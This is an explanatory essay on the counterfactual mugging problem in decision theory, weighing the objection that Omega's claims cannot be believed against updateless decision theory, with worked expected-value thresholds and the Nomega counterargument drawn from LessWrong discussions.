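# The objection that Omega cannot be believed in counterfactual mugging

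## The problem, the argument for paying, and what Omega asks you to believe

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. A being called Omega, which reliably predicts people's choices, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails. It asks you for $100. It adds that if the coin had landed heads, it would have paid you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 after tails. Vladimir Nesov posed the problem on 19 March 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, and its members still disagree about the answer. Much of the disagreement is over whether it can be rational to pay for a prize you already know you will not get. The credibility objection is a separate complaint that nobody could justifiably believe what Omega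 says about the coin and the offer, so you should keep your $100.

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) begins the scene after the coin toss. If you pay, "nothing else will happen differently in reality as a result." Omega can work out what you would do if asked, even if it never asks. Nesov also stipulates that Omega is "known to be absolutely honest and trustworthy, no word-twisting", so you know that the toss happened and that the $10,000 was on offer, and you only have to decide whether to pay.

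A postscript rules out two ways of avoiding the problem. The coin is deterministic, so even on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every quantum outcome happens in some branch, it lands the same way in nearly all of them. You therefore cannot console yourself with the thought that many other versions of you are collecting $10,000. You will also never meet Omega again, so paying cannot earn you a reputation or a better result in a later round.

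Nesov's argument for paying looks at the deal from before the toss, when each side of the coin had a probability of one half.

| | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying is ahead by $4,950 in the last column and behind by $100 in the tails column. Both figures are correct, and the puzzle is which column should guide someone who has just been told that the coin landed tails.

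*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from July 2009, raises the question of where the halves come from if the coin could only ever have landed tails. One answer, in the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*, is that the coin only has to be 50/50 for you. Omega could even say that it will toss the coin in a thousand years and has foreseen tails. The half is then a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that measures your ignorance about the coin. A reply in the same thread adds that Omega must not let its foreknowledge of the coin influence whether it makes the bet. If it only made the bet on coins that it knew would land tails, nobody would collect the $10,000, and people who pay would lose $100 each time.

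### Updating, policies and precommitment

In most accounts of rational choice, the agent updates its credences on what it has observed and then chooses by the updated credences. If the agent believes Omega, its credence in heads falls from 0.5 to 0 and its credence in tails rises to 1. Paying is now worth 0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses. *Precommitting to paying Omega* (topynate, 2009) traces the change with the Bellman equation, which values an action by the states it can lead to. Once tails has come up, the terms for heads drop out of the sum. By topynate's account, he wanted to be someone who pays until the "t" of "tails", when his preference reversed.

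The two best-known decision theories both imply that an agent should refuse to pay after tails. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they bring about, and evidential decision theory ranks them by what they are evidence for. After tails, paying neither brings about a $10,000 payout nor is evidence of one. Yet LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that an agent of either kind would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. Learning the result changes the agent's preference about paying, although its goals stay the same. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency.

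One remedy is to choose a policy instead of an act. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In Nesov's problem, the agent has a decision to make only when asked for money after tails, so there are two policies, which are the two rows of the table. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, compare agents that pick the best policy with agents that pick the best act given what they have seen. The two usually behave alike, because picking the best act given what you have seen is usually the best policy. When they differ, Soares and Fallenstein judge that the policy-chooser does better, since it can imitate the other agent whenever that is best, but the other agent cannot always imitate it. "Better" has to mean better on average over what might have been observed, because after tails the policy-chooser ends up $100 poorer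 than the other agent.

The other remedy is precommitment, which means binding yourself in advance. In Nesov's example, you sign a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if Omega asks for the money and you refuse. Even an agent that updates on the coin flip will then pay after tails, because it prefers losing $100 to losing $1,000. According to the LessWrong wiki, people generally agree that you should precommit if you can, and disagree only about what an agent that didn't precommit should do. In Nesov's problem you have had no chance to precommit, because you first hear of the game when Omega tells you how the coin landed.

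*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* is a recent defence of the idea that you can commit now, in general terms, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It also argues that the deterministic coin makes the problem hard to solve, even for philosophers who evaluate whole dispositions or rules instead of single acts. If they first update on tails, heads becomes an outcome that could never have occurred, so it gets no weight even when they evaluate a disposition. Paying therefore seems to require weights that the agent does not revise.

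### Why an updateless agent pays

Wei Dai (2009) proposed such a theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August, five months after Nesov's post. The name updateless decision theory (UDT) came later. Dai asks the reader to take the point of view of an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives all its memories and sensory data as input and returns a decision as output. Dai represents the world as a program that runs S, or as several such programs with weights if the agent is unsure which world it lives in. S works out how those programs would run if it returned each possible output for its input, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility by the original weights.

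In this procedure, the agent never sets a branch's probability to zero because of what it has seen. It may ignore a branch only if its output for this input makes no difference there. It can't ignore the heads branch of the mugging, because that branch contains Omega's prediction of what S does after tails.

Dai's first worked example is the counterfactual mugging, written as a few lines of Python. (His coin is the other way round, with the request coming after heads; the labels below are Nesov's.) It runs as follows:

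1. The agent starts with $100, and each side of the coin has a weight of 0.5.
2. On tails, the program runs S on the input "tails". The balance ends at $0 if S gives the money and stays at $100 if it does not.
3. On heads, the program runs Omega's prediction of S on the input "tails". The balance ends at $10,100 if the prediction is that S gives the money, and stays at $100 otherwise.
4. With an accurate prediction, giving is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050 and keeping is worth $100.

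The gap is $4,950, as in Nesov's sum. The updating agent described earlier could accept every line of this program and value money the same way, but it would still refuse to pay, because by the time it chooses it has changed the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and 1.

Soares and Fallenstein find two separate ideas in Dai's theory. The first is to select a policy before updating. The second is to treat a decision as fixing the output of an algorithm wherever that output matters, including inside a prediction. The second idea explains how paying after tails can be linked to the payout on heads without causing it. What S does after tails and what Omega predicts S would do after tails both depend on the same function, so choosing its output settles both, provided Omega is any good at predicting.

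Dai requires only that giving the money makes the favourable prediction more likely by a large enough margin. At Nesov's stakes that margin is small. Let *a* be the probability that Omega predicts payment from an agent that would pay, and *b* the probability that it predicts payment from one that would refuse. Paying is better when 0.5 × $10,000 × (*a* − *b*) exceeds 0.5 × $100, which means *a* − *b* must be greater than 0.01. A predictor that is equally accurate about both kinds of agent has to be right just over 50.5% of the time. A commenter called brianm, writing under topynate's post, observed that even 50.1% would be enough with suitable payoffs (the prize would have to be more than 500 times the payment). He added that the agent must be unable to fool the method of prediction. These thresholds apply to Omega's accuracy, and the probability that Omega is telling the truth has a separate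 threshold.

Dai's original algorithm chose an output only for the input it received. In February 2010 he revised it to search over whole policies, and Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* lists this version as UDT1.1. The two versions give the same answer in counterfactual mugging because it involves only one choice.

Put more simply, the theory says that you should do whatever your earlier self would have committed you to doing. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes it this way and illustrates it with a card game that doesn't involve Omega. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice but cannot see her, then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a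 hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents either way. *Embedded Agency* calls this game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. When Alice hides a low card, she gives up 25 cents to reduce what she would have lost if she had drawn a high card.

They also point out that the earlier self can only settle what to do in situations it was able to foresee. A UDT agent acts on its prior, the credences it has before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Nesov's problem gives the reader the relevant part of that prior by stating that Omega and its offer are real and that the odds are even. An agent that met Omega without a problem statement would have to come up with those credences itself.

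### What is in the speech

The $4,950 calculation relies on at least five claims, and in Nesov's telling the agent gets all of them from Omega.

1. Omega tossed a fair coin. If Omega hands the coin over, the agent can toss it a few hundred times and look for a bias. That would not show that Omega tossed this coin, or that it would have made the same bet had it foreseen heads.
2. The coin landed tails. This is the easiest claim to check, since a witness or a recording would do. Nesov's agent has neither.
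3. Omega is asking for the money because of tails. The agent can observe the request. It cannot observe whether Omega would have made the same request after heads.
4. Heads would have brought $10,000. The agent might confirm that Omega has the money. After tails it cannot watch Omega pay.
5. The payout depended on a reliable prediction. The agent could test Omega's skill on other questions, which might show that Omega can predict people. It would not show that Omega would have let a prediction decide who got paid. Nor does the agent's own choice test anything, because Omega announces no prediction to compare it with.

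The agent could in principle check the second claim and part of the first by ordinary inspection. The other three are wholly or partly about what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Evidence for them has to come from outside the encounter, such as from other people whose coins landed heads. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, suggested that readers imagine a world in which Omega is familiar and has a long record of keeping such promises.

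### Two ways to refuse

People who keep the $100 do so for two different reasons, which are easy to confuse. Some believe everything Omega tells them and still refuse. For example, topynate imagines an Omega with a perfect record that proves its powers on the spot. He accepts the proof but declines to pay, because once the coin has landed tails, the heads branch no longer counts in his decision. His disagreement is about updating, so better evidence of Omega's honesty would not change his answer.

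The other kind of refuser doubts Omega's report. In the comments on Nesov's post, one person recited Omega's speech in the first person and asked everyone on the forum for $100. One reader replied, "I don't believe you." Another objected that the recital had omitted the condition that "we have sufficient reason to believe everything you say." A third accepted that the problem assumes certainty about Omega's trustworthiness, but could not see how anyone could reach it. None of these replies requires rejecting Dai's theory. Someone could agree that an agent should pay a real Omega and still keep the $100, because they think hearing the speech gives them too little reason to believe they have met one.

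## The case for refusing an Omega you cannot check

A stranger who asks you for $100 because of a coin toss you did not see probably just wants the money. A commenter argued for refusing on these grounds in a 2009 LessWrong discussion about whether puzzles like Nesov's might lead decision theory astray. The commenter said that when you meet a supposed Omega, you should start by assuming that a human is trying to fool you, and so you should not pay. It would take an extraordinary amount of evidence to shift that assumption even a little.

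The commenter did allow that evidence could shift it. You would then consider that Omega might do exactly what it says, give you the same outcome whatever you choose, openly break its word, or apply a hidden bonus or penalty. You would give each possibility a probability and follow the decision algorithm with the highest expected utility across all of them. This is close to Dai's own procedure, except that the worlds the agent might be living in now include some where Omega lies.

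### Con artists and magicians

A LessWrong discussion post, *Is Omega Impossible?*, gives reasons for suspecting a con artist first. Its main example is Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle in which Omega offers you two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if Omega predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. Versions of the problem often add that Omega has been right 100 times out of 100, which the poster calls "PATHETIC evidence" that Omega is not a con man. Millions of people have seen a magician find a signed card in an apparently sealed envelope that in fact had a razor slit in it. A similar trick could move $1 million into or out of a box after you had chosen. A record of 75% would not reassure the poster either, since a clever con artist might fail on purpose now and then to seem bound by real limits.

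A likelihood ratio shows how far the complaint about the 100 successes is right. It is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, and you multiply the old odds between the hypotheses by it to get the new odds. Someone guessing at random between two options would get 100 right about once in 10^30 attempts, so the record almost rules out luck. But a magician who can change what is in the box would get 100 out of 100, just as a real predictor would. The ratio between those two hypotheses is 1, so the record doesn't change the odds between them.

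The poster would still take only the one box. If the con artist makes one-boxers rich, you may as well play along, however the trick works. Fraud is harder to detect in counterfactual mugging, because someone who pays after tails has no box to open and no money to count, as a Newcomb player does. An impostor who would never have paid out on heads could make Omega's speech without owning $10,000.

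Omega's motives are also a problem. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one person asked what use an omnipotent agent could have for $100, and why it would ask for the money once it had simulated the answer. A human who makes the same speech has an obvious use for the money. Another commenter compared the offer to a deal with a "not-necessarily-evil devil", where you should think it very likely that you have no idea what is really going on, even if you are sure the devil isn't lying and its wording seems perfectly clear.

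### The fifteen murders

Another commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed a version with higher stakes. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega might have explained the secrets of friendly artificial intelligence, which would reliably act in humanity's interest. Instead, Omega asks you to murder 15 people. The commenter stipulated that Omega "remains completely trustworthy, if a bit sick." Someone replied that raising the stakes doesn't work, because you are more likely to have gone insane than to have received such a request from Omega.

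The reply cites Yudkowsky's essay *Ethical Injunctions*, which proposes the strange-sounding rule that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it is the right thing to do. The reason is that you are far more likely to have made a mistake. You only ever have your own conclusion about what is right, and if your reasoning ends in murder, that is a strong sign that it went wrong. The commenter applied the same thought to perception, since people do suffer delusions that order them to kill and nobody has yet met an Omega.

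Yudkowsky answered this reply by imagining a world with a familiar, promise-keeping Omega, where nobody would think you insane for believing in it. He wrote that picturing other people with similar dilemmas made him feel much less uncomfortable, which suggested to him that part of what he had taken for a purely ethical constraint was social. His answer removes the insanity explanation by changing the background evidence, so it does not show that you could trust such a request in our world, where that evidence is missing.

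One commenter in the thread argued that if you accept the insanity reply, you might as well conclude that you are more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega at all, whatever it asks for. Another called the reply a dodge, asked what you would do if you assumed you were sane, and doubted that replacing $100 with 15 lives had to make madness the better explanation. A commenter who said they would "of course" commit the murders still called trusting Omega at such high stakes a big assumption.

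Omega's demand affects both what you should suspect and how much harm complying could do. If Omega demands murder, you have reason to suspect that you are deluded, and if you are, complying kills 15 people for nothing. A demand for $100 is a reason to suspect fraud, but you can lose at most $100, so a fairly small chance that Omega is real might justify paying.

### Could any evidence be enough?

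Some doubts about Omega seem to allow no such chance. The commenter who could see no way of becoming certain that Omega is trustworthy was explaining the puzzle's premises to someone who had called Omega capricious. A third person suggested replacing the assumption of honesty with the experience of having played a billion rounds of Newcomb's problem with Omega. The reply was that people take only about ten million breaths a year, so a billion rounds would take a century at one round per breath, and anyone who remembered playing that many should suspect that they were a simulation. They would then have reason to doubt the memories that were supposed to support Omega's honesty.

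Suspecting that you are a simulation is not clearly a reason to refuse, though. Other commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* argued that you cannot tell whether you are the real person or the copy that Omega runs to make its prediction. If you are the copy and Omega is honest, handing over simulated money may win the real you $10,000.

A stricter version of the credibility objection is that no evidence could ever justify paying. This would follow if your credence in an honest Omega were fixed at zero, or if it started too low to justify paying and every impostor could fake every sign of honesty. It doesn't follow merely because you can never be certain.

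A credence of exactly zero makes evidence useless, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so anyone who holds it has settled the question before hearing any evidence. But few people who doubt Omega can have a credence of zero. *Absolute Authority*, another LessWrong essay, imagines a believer to whom God appears and says that the whole religion is true except for the Virgin Birth. If that would change the believer's mind, they were never absolutely certain of the Virgin Birth, because a belief you could give up cannot have a probability of exactly one. By the same reasoning, if you can describe anything that would persuade you that Omega is honest, your credence in an honest Omega is above zero.

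As one commenter on *Is Omega Impossible?* remembers it, a NASA engineer told the physicist Richard Feynman that a rocket motor had zero probability of exploding on takeoff. Feynman objected, and the engineer changed his answer to "epsilon", meaning some very small number. Feynman then asked what epsilon was and how the engineer had arrived at it. The commenter was criticising people who are too sure of Omega, but someone who is sure that Omega is a fraud should also be able to say what probability they give to Omega being honest and how they arrived at it.

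The argument from fakery is better. In a discussion of another puzzle about Omega, a LessWrong commenter argued that an agent with godlike power could fake evidence of any other trait it wanted, so its displays of honesty would not be evidence of honesty. If Omega turned the sky green with purple spots, you would learn that it was powerful, but not whether it kept its promises.

Bayes' rule shows what this does to your credence:

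odds of honesty after the display = odds before × (probability of the display if Omega is honest ÷ probability of the display if it is an impostor)

If every impostor can put on exactly the display that an honest Omega would, the display is equally likely from either, so the ratio is 1. Your credence stays where it was, whether that was 5% or one in a million. Perfect fakery therefore means the display can't raise your trust in Omega, but it gives you no reason to lower it either. To lower your credence, you would have to see something that impostors are more likely to produce than honest beings are.

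Most impostors are not perfect. If only one in a thousand could put on the display, and an honest Omega certainly would, then seeing it multiplies the odds of honesty by 1,000. The display rules out ordinary con artists but leaves the very few impostors who can fake almost anything, and more displays of the same kind won't rule those out. It would be odd for such a powerful impostor to try this scam, though, since it could presumably get $100 without asking you for it.

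Evidence that Omega does not control can separate even a skilled impostor from an honest being. Suppose an old friend tells you that Omega tossed heads and paid her $10,000. An impostor could cheaply hire an actor to tell you this, but to get your friend to say it, the impostor would have to pay her the money or corrupt her. Witnesses you choose are therefore more reliable than witnesses Omega brings. You could also compare what Omega has told different people about its coin. Suppose it has approached 20 of your friends, all of whom would pay and would tell you about a win. If all 20 heard "tails", a fair coin would produce that result only about once in a million times.

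You can still imagine a deceiver who controls your friends, your bank and your memory, which would leave you with no outside evidence. But the same doubt applies to your belief that you have $100 or that anyone is asking for it, so it seems to give you no particular reason to distrust Omega.

### How much trust paying takes

The following example does not come from any of the threads. A being introduces itself as Omega and explains the game. Let *q* be your credence, before you hear how the coin landed, that it is honest. Otherwise it is an impostor, and impostors always say "tails", because nobody would pay them after heads. A hallucinated Omega counts as an impostor, since it would never have paid you. The example assumes that an honest Omega predicts perfectly and that each dollar is worth as much to you as any other.

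| What happens | Credence beforehand | Result if your policy is to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Omega, heads | *q*/2 | +$10,000 |
| Honest Omega, "tails" | *q*/2 | −$100 |
| Impostor, "tails" | 1 − *q* | −$100 |

Refusing is worth $0 whether or not Omega is honest. Paying is worth $4,950 on average if Omega is honest, as in Nesov's calculation, and loses $100 if it is not. If *q* is the probability that Omega is honest, paying is the better policy when 4,950*q* is greater than 100(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above about 1.98%.

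Hearing "tails" should make you more suspicious, because an impostor always says it and an honest Omega says it only half the time. This is 2 to 1 evidence for an impostor, and it lowers your credence that Omega is honest from *q* to *q*/(2 − *q*). The earlier threshold of 1.98% therefore becomes 1%, so paying is the better policy if you are still more than 1% confident that Omega is honest after hearing "tails".

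A quicker way to get the 1% threshold is to divide $100 by $10,000. You pay the $100 whoever is asking. The $10,000 gets the same weight as your credence that you are in the honest "tails" row, because the two rows for an honest Omega have equal weight.

Relaxing the assumptions raises the threshold after "tails". If Omega is right only 75% of the time about both payers and refusers, paying improves your chance of the prize by half as much, and the threshold rises to 2%. If $10,000 is also worth only 50 times as much to you as $100, it rises to 4%. Both thresholds are still low, and a larger promised prize would lower them again, though that creates other difficulties.

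A sceptic should have no trouble arguing that a stranger in the street has less than a 1.98% chance of being an honest Omega. Many people want $100, and no being is known to predict choices and pay out on heads. If you start with a credence of one in a million, then to reach 1.98% you would need evidence about 20,000 times as likely to come from an honest Omega as from an impostor. A display that one impostor in a thousand could fake would be too weak, but one that only one in 25,000 could fake would be just enough.

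The credibility objection succeeds against someone who would pay an honest Omega if it shows that their credence that Omega is honest is below the threshold for paying. Showing that they can't be certain is not enough, because at Nesov's stakes paying would still be the better policy even if they were 98% sure that they were talking to an impostor.

An agent that updates on tails refuses even when it is certain that Omega is honest, so the threshold doesn't affect its decision.

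## The reply that Omega's honesty is part of the problem

A defender of paying can accept all of this arithmetic and answer that Nesov's problem doesn't require it, because Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest and the reader doesn't have to establish what is stipulated. Similar doubts came up in a discussion of the Lifespan Dilemma, in which Omega offers you vastly longer lives in return for slightly higher chances of dying today. A participant asked how anyone could know that Omega wasn't selling the Brooklyn Bridge. One LessWrong commenter compared doubters to people who hear the puzzle about ferrying a fox, a goose and some grain across a river and say they would look for a second boat. Another replied that Omega's perfect reliability is "completely implausible", but that the convention of assuming it keeps attention on the offer rather than on whether Omega will honour it.

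The convention helps separate the two kinds of refuser, because someone who refuses to pay when they know Omega is honest can't be refusing out of distrust.

The 2009 discussion that produced the advice to suspect a human trickster began with a similar worry. Its author imagined an Omega that sets the standard puzzles but secretly pays a huge bonus to anyone who gets them all wrong. "That is not Omega," a commenter replied. In these problems Omega is trustworthy by definition, so it can't lie about a payoff or leave one out. A demigod with hidden payoffs would need a different name. But you could accept this definition and still doubt that the being in front of you fits it.

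The honesty clause also has a more technical purpose, which a commenter explains in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a thread on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum. An updateless agent's decision can depend on possible situations that the problem doesn't mention. The standard remedy is to agree to disregard them, which the commenter calls "the whole reason for introducing the trustworthiness clause". An agent that is certain of the situation Omega describes gives other situations no weight. The commenter regards thought experiments as tests of particular features of a decision theory, and recommends changing the experiment if an unmentioned situation interferes with the test.

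Some participants in the Lifespan Dilemma discussion thought that questioning the premises was worthwhile, especially for someone who can also solve the problem as stated. Even a strict defender of the convention allowed one exception, for premises that contradict each other. The comments on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, contain an example. (FDT is functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT.) In the Bomb puzzle, a predictor puts a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicts that you will take the right-hand one, and leaves a note telling you her prediction. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. But if the note always reports her prediction truthfully, someone who always does the opposite will make her wrong every time. Counterfactual mugging has no such contradiction, because Omega doesn't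 announce its prediction and nothing you do can make its speech false.

### A card game with no stranger in it

The card game described earlier is a variant of counterfactual mugging that Scott Garrabrant published in June 2018. According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* page, he prefers it because Nesov's version feels like an attempt to trick you. In the card game, the player creates the problem by trying to keep a secret.

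Alice may show her card or hide it, and she loses *p*² dollars, where *p* is Bob's stated probability that the card is high. Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² dollars if it is high. If his real credence in a high card is *c*, his expected loss is *c*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *c*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *c*. He therefore does best by stating his real credence, and Alice does not have to rely on his good character.

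Bob can work out Alice's policy, and she has four to choose from:

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide both | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show low, hide high | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Hide low, show high | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show both | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

Only the first policy keeps Bob from knowing which card she has.

Suppose Alice has drawn a low card. Showing it would save her 25 cents, so she will show it if she updates on her card, even though the best policy is to hide it. This is the same conflict as in Nesov's problem, but Alice has seen the card for herself, and the rules determine what she would have lost with a high card. Someone who keeps their $100 only because they distrust Omega should therefore be willing to hide the low card. If they would show it, they have an objection to updateless choice that doesn't depend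 on Omega's honesty.

The game still requires some trust, because Alice must believe that Bob can predict her. One LessWrong commenter saw no reason to hide a low card in a one-off game unless Bob is a fairly powerful predictor. Suppose that Bob may be unable to work out Alice's policy, in which case he says one half about any hidden card. Then always hiding her card is better for Alice than showing it only when it is low, if her credence that Bob can work out her policy is above one third. She could get evidence about his ability by watching him play against other people.

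An ordinary insurance contract also removes the trust problem, but it removes the puzzle with it. In the 2009 discussion, a commenter compared Omega to an insurer who asks for $1,000 and says it would have given you $300,000 had it found out that your house was going to burn down. Nesov answered that when you buy real insurance, you still think your house might burn down, so you don't have to set aside anything you have learned. Alice has already seen her card when she decides, so her case keeps the puzzle.

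### Why keep the honesty and drop the coin?

The Alignment Forum thread's original poster was not satisfied with the explanation of the honesty clause. The agent can come to believe Omega only after meeting it, but UDT tells the agent to follow the policy that was best by its prior from before the meeting. If the agent may update on Omega's honesty, the poster asked, "why not update on the result of the coin-flip?" If it may not, it should follow the policy that was best by the original prior, which might give honest Omegas very little weight.

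People who apply UDT to a puzzle usually avoid this by giving the agent the puzzle's own probabilities as its prior. But Abram Demski asks in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* how the agent could have arrived at the right prior.

*Critiques of FDT* suggests instead that you never learn how the coin landed. It quotes Nesov's honesty clause without questioning it and compares his problem with Identical Rooms. In that problem, Omega tosses a fair coin and puts you to sleep in one of two identical white rooms, depending on the result. When you wake, you can take a box that holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking it is worth $4,950 on average. Asking whether you should take it "if the coin came up tails" doesn't help you decide, because you can't tell whether it did.

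The post argues that counterfactual mugging has the same structure if Omega predicts your choice by simulating you. After heads, a simulated Omega tells the simulated you that the coin landed tails. You can't tell whether you are the simulation, so hearing "tails" leaves the probability of tails at one half. An agent that reasons this way can update on everything it has really learned and still pay.

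This answers the poster's question, but it weakens the honesty clause somewhat, because the simulated Omega's statement about the coin is false. You can trust the speech only if you are the real person hearing it. The argument also requires that you might be a simulation. A commenter on the post asked what would happen in Bomb if the predictor analysed your brain instead, and said you would then have no particular reason to think you might be a simulated copy. Nesov says only that Omega can compute what you would do, which allows either method. UDT recommends paying in both cases, so its case for setting aside the coin can't depend on this argument.

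### Nomega

If the original prior is what counts, it may include beings that reward the opposite behaviour. A LessWrong post from November 2020 imagined one called Nomega, which pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega after tails and nothing to anyone who would pay. Suppose that, before it has met either, an agent thinks Omega and Nomega equally likely to be the one that exists:

| What the agent might face | Probability | If it would pay Omega | If it would refuse |
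|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega | 0.5 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

The agent should refuse, even though nobody in the table is lying. When it meets Omega, it learns that it is not in the Nomega row. But it also learns that it is not in the heads row, so if it drops the Nomega row for that reason, it seems to have no grounds for keeping the heads row.

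At these payoffs, Omega adds an average of $4,950 to the value of paying, and Nomega adds $10,000 to the value of refusing. Paying therefore has the higher expected value only if Omega is more than about 2.02 times as likely as Nomega.

A commenter on the 2020 post thought there was much better reason to believe in Omega, because Omega has appeared and Nomega hasn't. The poster asked whether that broke UDT's rule against updating. The commenter described an agent that expects, with 75% probability, a sign telling it to press a red button for $5, and otherwise a sign telling it to press a green one. If it sees the green sign, it presses green without changing its prior, because this choice has no effect in the worlds with the red sign. The poster answered that what the agent does when Omega asks for money determines what Nomega pays, so the Nomega row still counts. The poster is right, since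 Dai's procedure lets an agent ignore a world only if its output makes no difference there.

Nesov replied that the post's argument "proves too much", since a suitable Nomega can force any conclusion in any thought experiment of this kind. One Nomega could reward people for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, and another could reward them for cooperating. He also suggested a Nomega that pays $50,000 to people who would pay Omega. If that Nomega replaces the one in the table, paying is worth $27,475 and refusing is worth nothing. He concluded that thought experiments should exclude such beings.

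In reply, the poster compared paying Omega to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. A common objection to the wager is that a god with the opposite preferences might be just as likely. The poster said that in Newcomb's problem you can ignore gods who might turn up, because only a wager would make you consider them. In counterfactual mugging, the poster argued, committing to pay is itself a bet that one particular god exists, made before you have any evidence of it, so you should ignore Omega too. Nesov answered that expected utility gives no special status to making no commitment, since refusing is also a policy and its value depends on the same unknown beings.

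### Do the Nomegas cancel?

Nesov added that you don't strictly need to exclude Nomegas. If nobody specifies what they want, their incentives are "all over the place" and almost certainly cancel out. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a more recent defence of FDT, makes a similar argument about problems that deceive the agent. In one, a being called Omicron gives you $1 million if you would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent would take only one, so it ends up with $1,000, while a causal decision theory agent gets $1,001,000. In the mirror-image problem, the being rewards people who would take one box, and the payoffs are swapped. If the two problems have equal weight, each agent's total is $1,002,000, so the problems together favour neither theory.

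The cancelling requires equal stakes as well as equal weights. A commenter on that post pairs a small Newcomb's problem, with prizes of $1 and $1,000, with a version of Omicron's game with prizes of $1 million and $1 billion. An FDT agent that gives both problems equal weight will take both boxes in the small one, because it cares more about the possible billion. The commenter concludes that a problem has an answer only after you specify which other problems to consider and how much weight each one gets.

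It is also unclear why Omega shouldn't cancel out along with the rest. An older LessWrong exchange offers one explanation. One commenter proposed pairing each being with a twin that swaps its treatment of payers and refusers, and treating the two as equally likely. Omega's twin makes the same speech but rewards people who would refuse, so it is lying. The problem says that Omega is trustworthy, which makes the lying twin much less likely than Omega, so the two no longer cancel. The other participant objected that if liars count for less, some of the other pairs stop cancelling too, because only one twin in them lies. The first commenter had already admitted to being uneasy that tiny probabilities might dominate the decision when the symmetry breaks, especially at high stakes.

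### Whether Omega is likelier than Nomega

The commenter with the button example also made an argument that doesn't depend on cancelling. Under the Solomonoff prior, a formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis loses half its weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. A description of Nomega has to include Omega, because Nomega responds to what you would do if you met Omega. If that takes 100 extra bits, Nomega is about 10^30 times less likely than Omega. The poster objected that Nomega could predict you without running a simulation of you and Omega. The commenter answered that this makes no difference, because Nomega must still reason about Omega in some way, and the reference to Omega lengthens the description.

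That answer works against the Nomega in the table. Two extra bits in Nomega's description would make Omega four times as likely as Nomega, and paying requires a ratio of only 2.02. The answer works less well against beings that offer larger prizes. If every dollar mattered equally, a Nomega with a 100-bit handicap would still make refusing the better choice by offering more than about $6 × 10^33, and a number of that size takes far fewer than 100 bits to write down. Some beings that reward refusers can also be described without mentioning Omega. One that rewards people for turning down any stranger who asks for money over an unseen coin toss might be simpler than Omega.

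A commenter called Paul, apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives a third answer in the Alignment Forum thread. He says that people normally specify the agent's prior in thought experiments, but that a real agent would presumably have some broad prior and would pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. He thus accepts that the decision depends on the prior. At the stakes in the table, though, muggers have to be about twice as likely as anti-muggers, not just more likely, because Omega pays out only after heads and Nomega always does. If Nomega also tossed a coin before paying, a ratio of 1.01 would be enough.

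The person who started the thread accepted that this made sense, but doubted that anyone knows enough to say what policy UDT would choose for a given prior, and so questioned UDT's usefulness. The commenter who had explained the honesty clause saw no difficulty for the thought experiment, because if a broad prior turned out to favour anti-muggers, you would just rewrite the problem to exclude them.

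### When a stranger makes the speech

Nesov answers the question about the coin most fully in his exchange with the 2020 post's author. He describes a hypothetical state of knowledge that includes the description of the problem but not the result of the toss. No agent is ever in that state. He asks why you should give up your knowledge of the coin and not your knowledge of the problem, and answers "No reason". UDT aims to set aside all knowledge. But setting aside only the result of the toss, and keeping what you know about Omega, gives a problem that you can solve, and he thinks a UDT agent that notices this will commit to paying. By the same reasoning, it should commit to refusing where it knows that a Nomega operates.

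An author has good reason to state a problem in a way that makes it solvable, but that is a weaker reason for an agent to act on the solution. An agent that gave Omega and Nomega equal weight would lose $2,525 on average by paying, even though the calculation is easier without Nomega. UDT recommends paying given the honesty clause and a prior that leaves out rival beings, but the clause does not supply that prior to an agent that meets someone claiming to be Omega.

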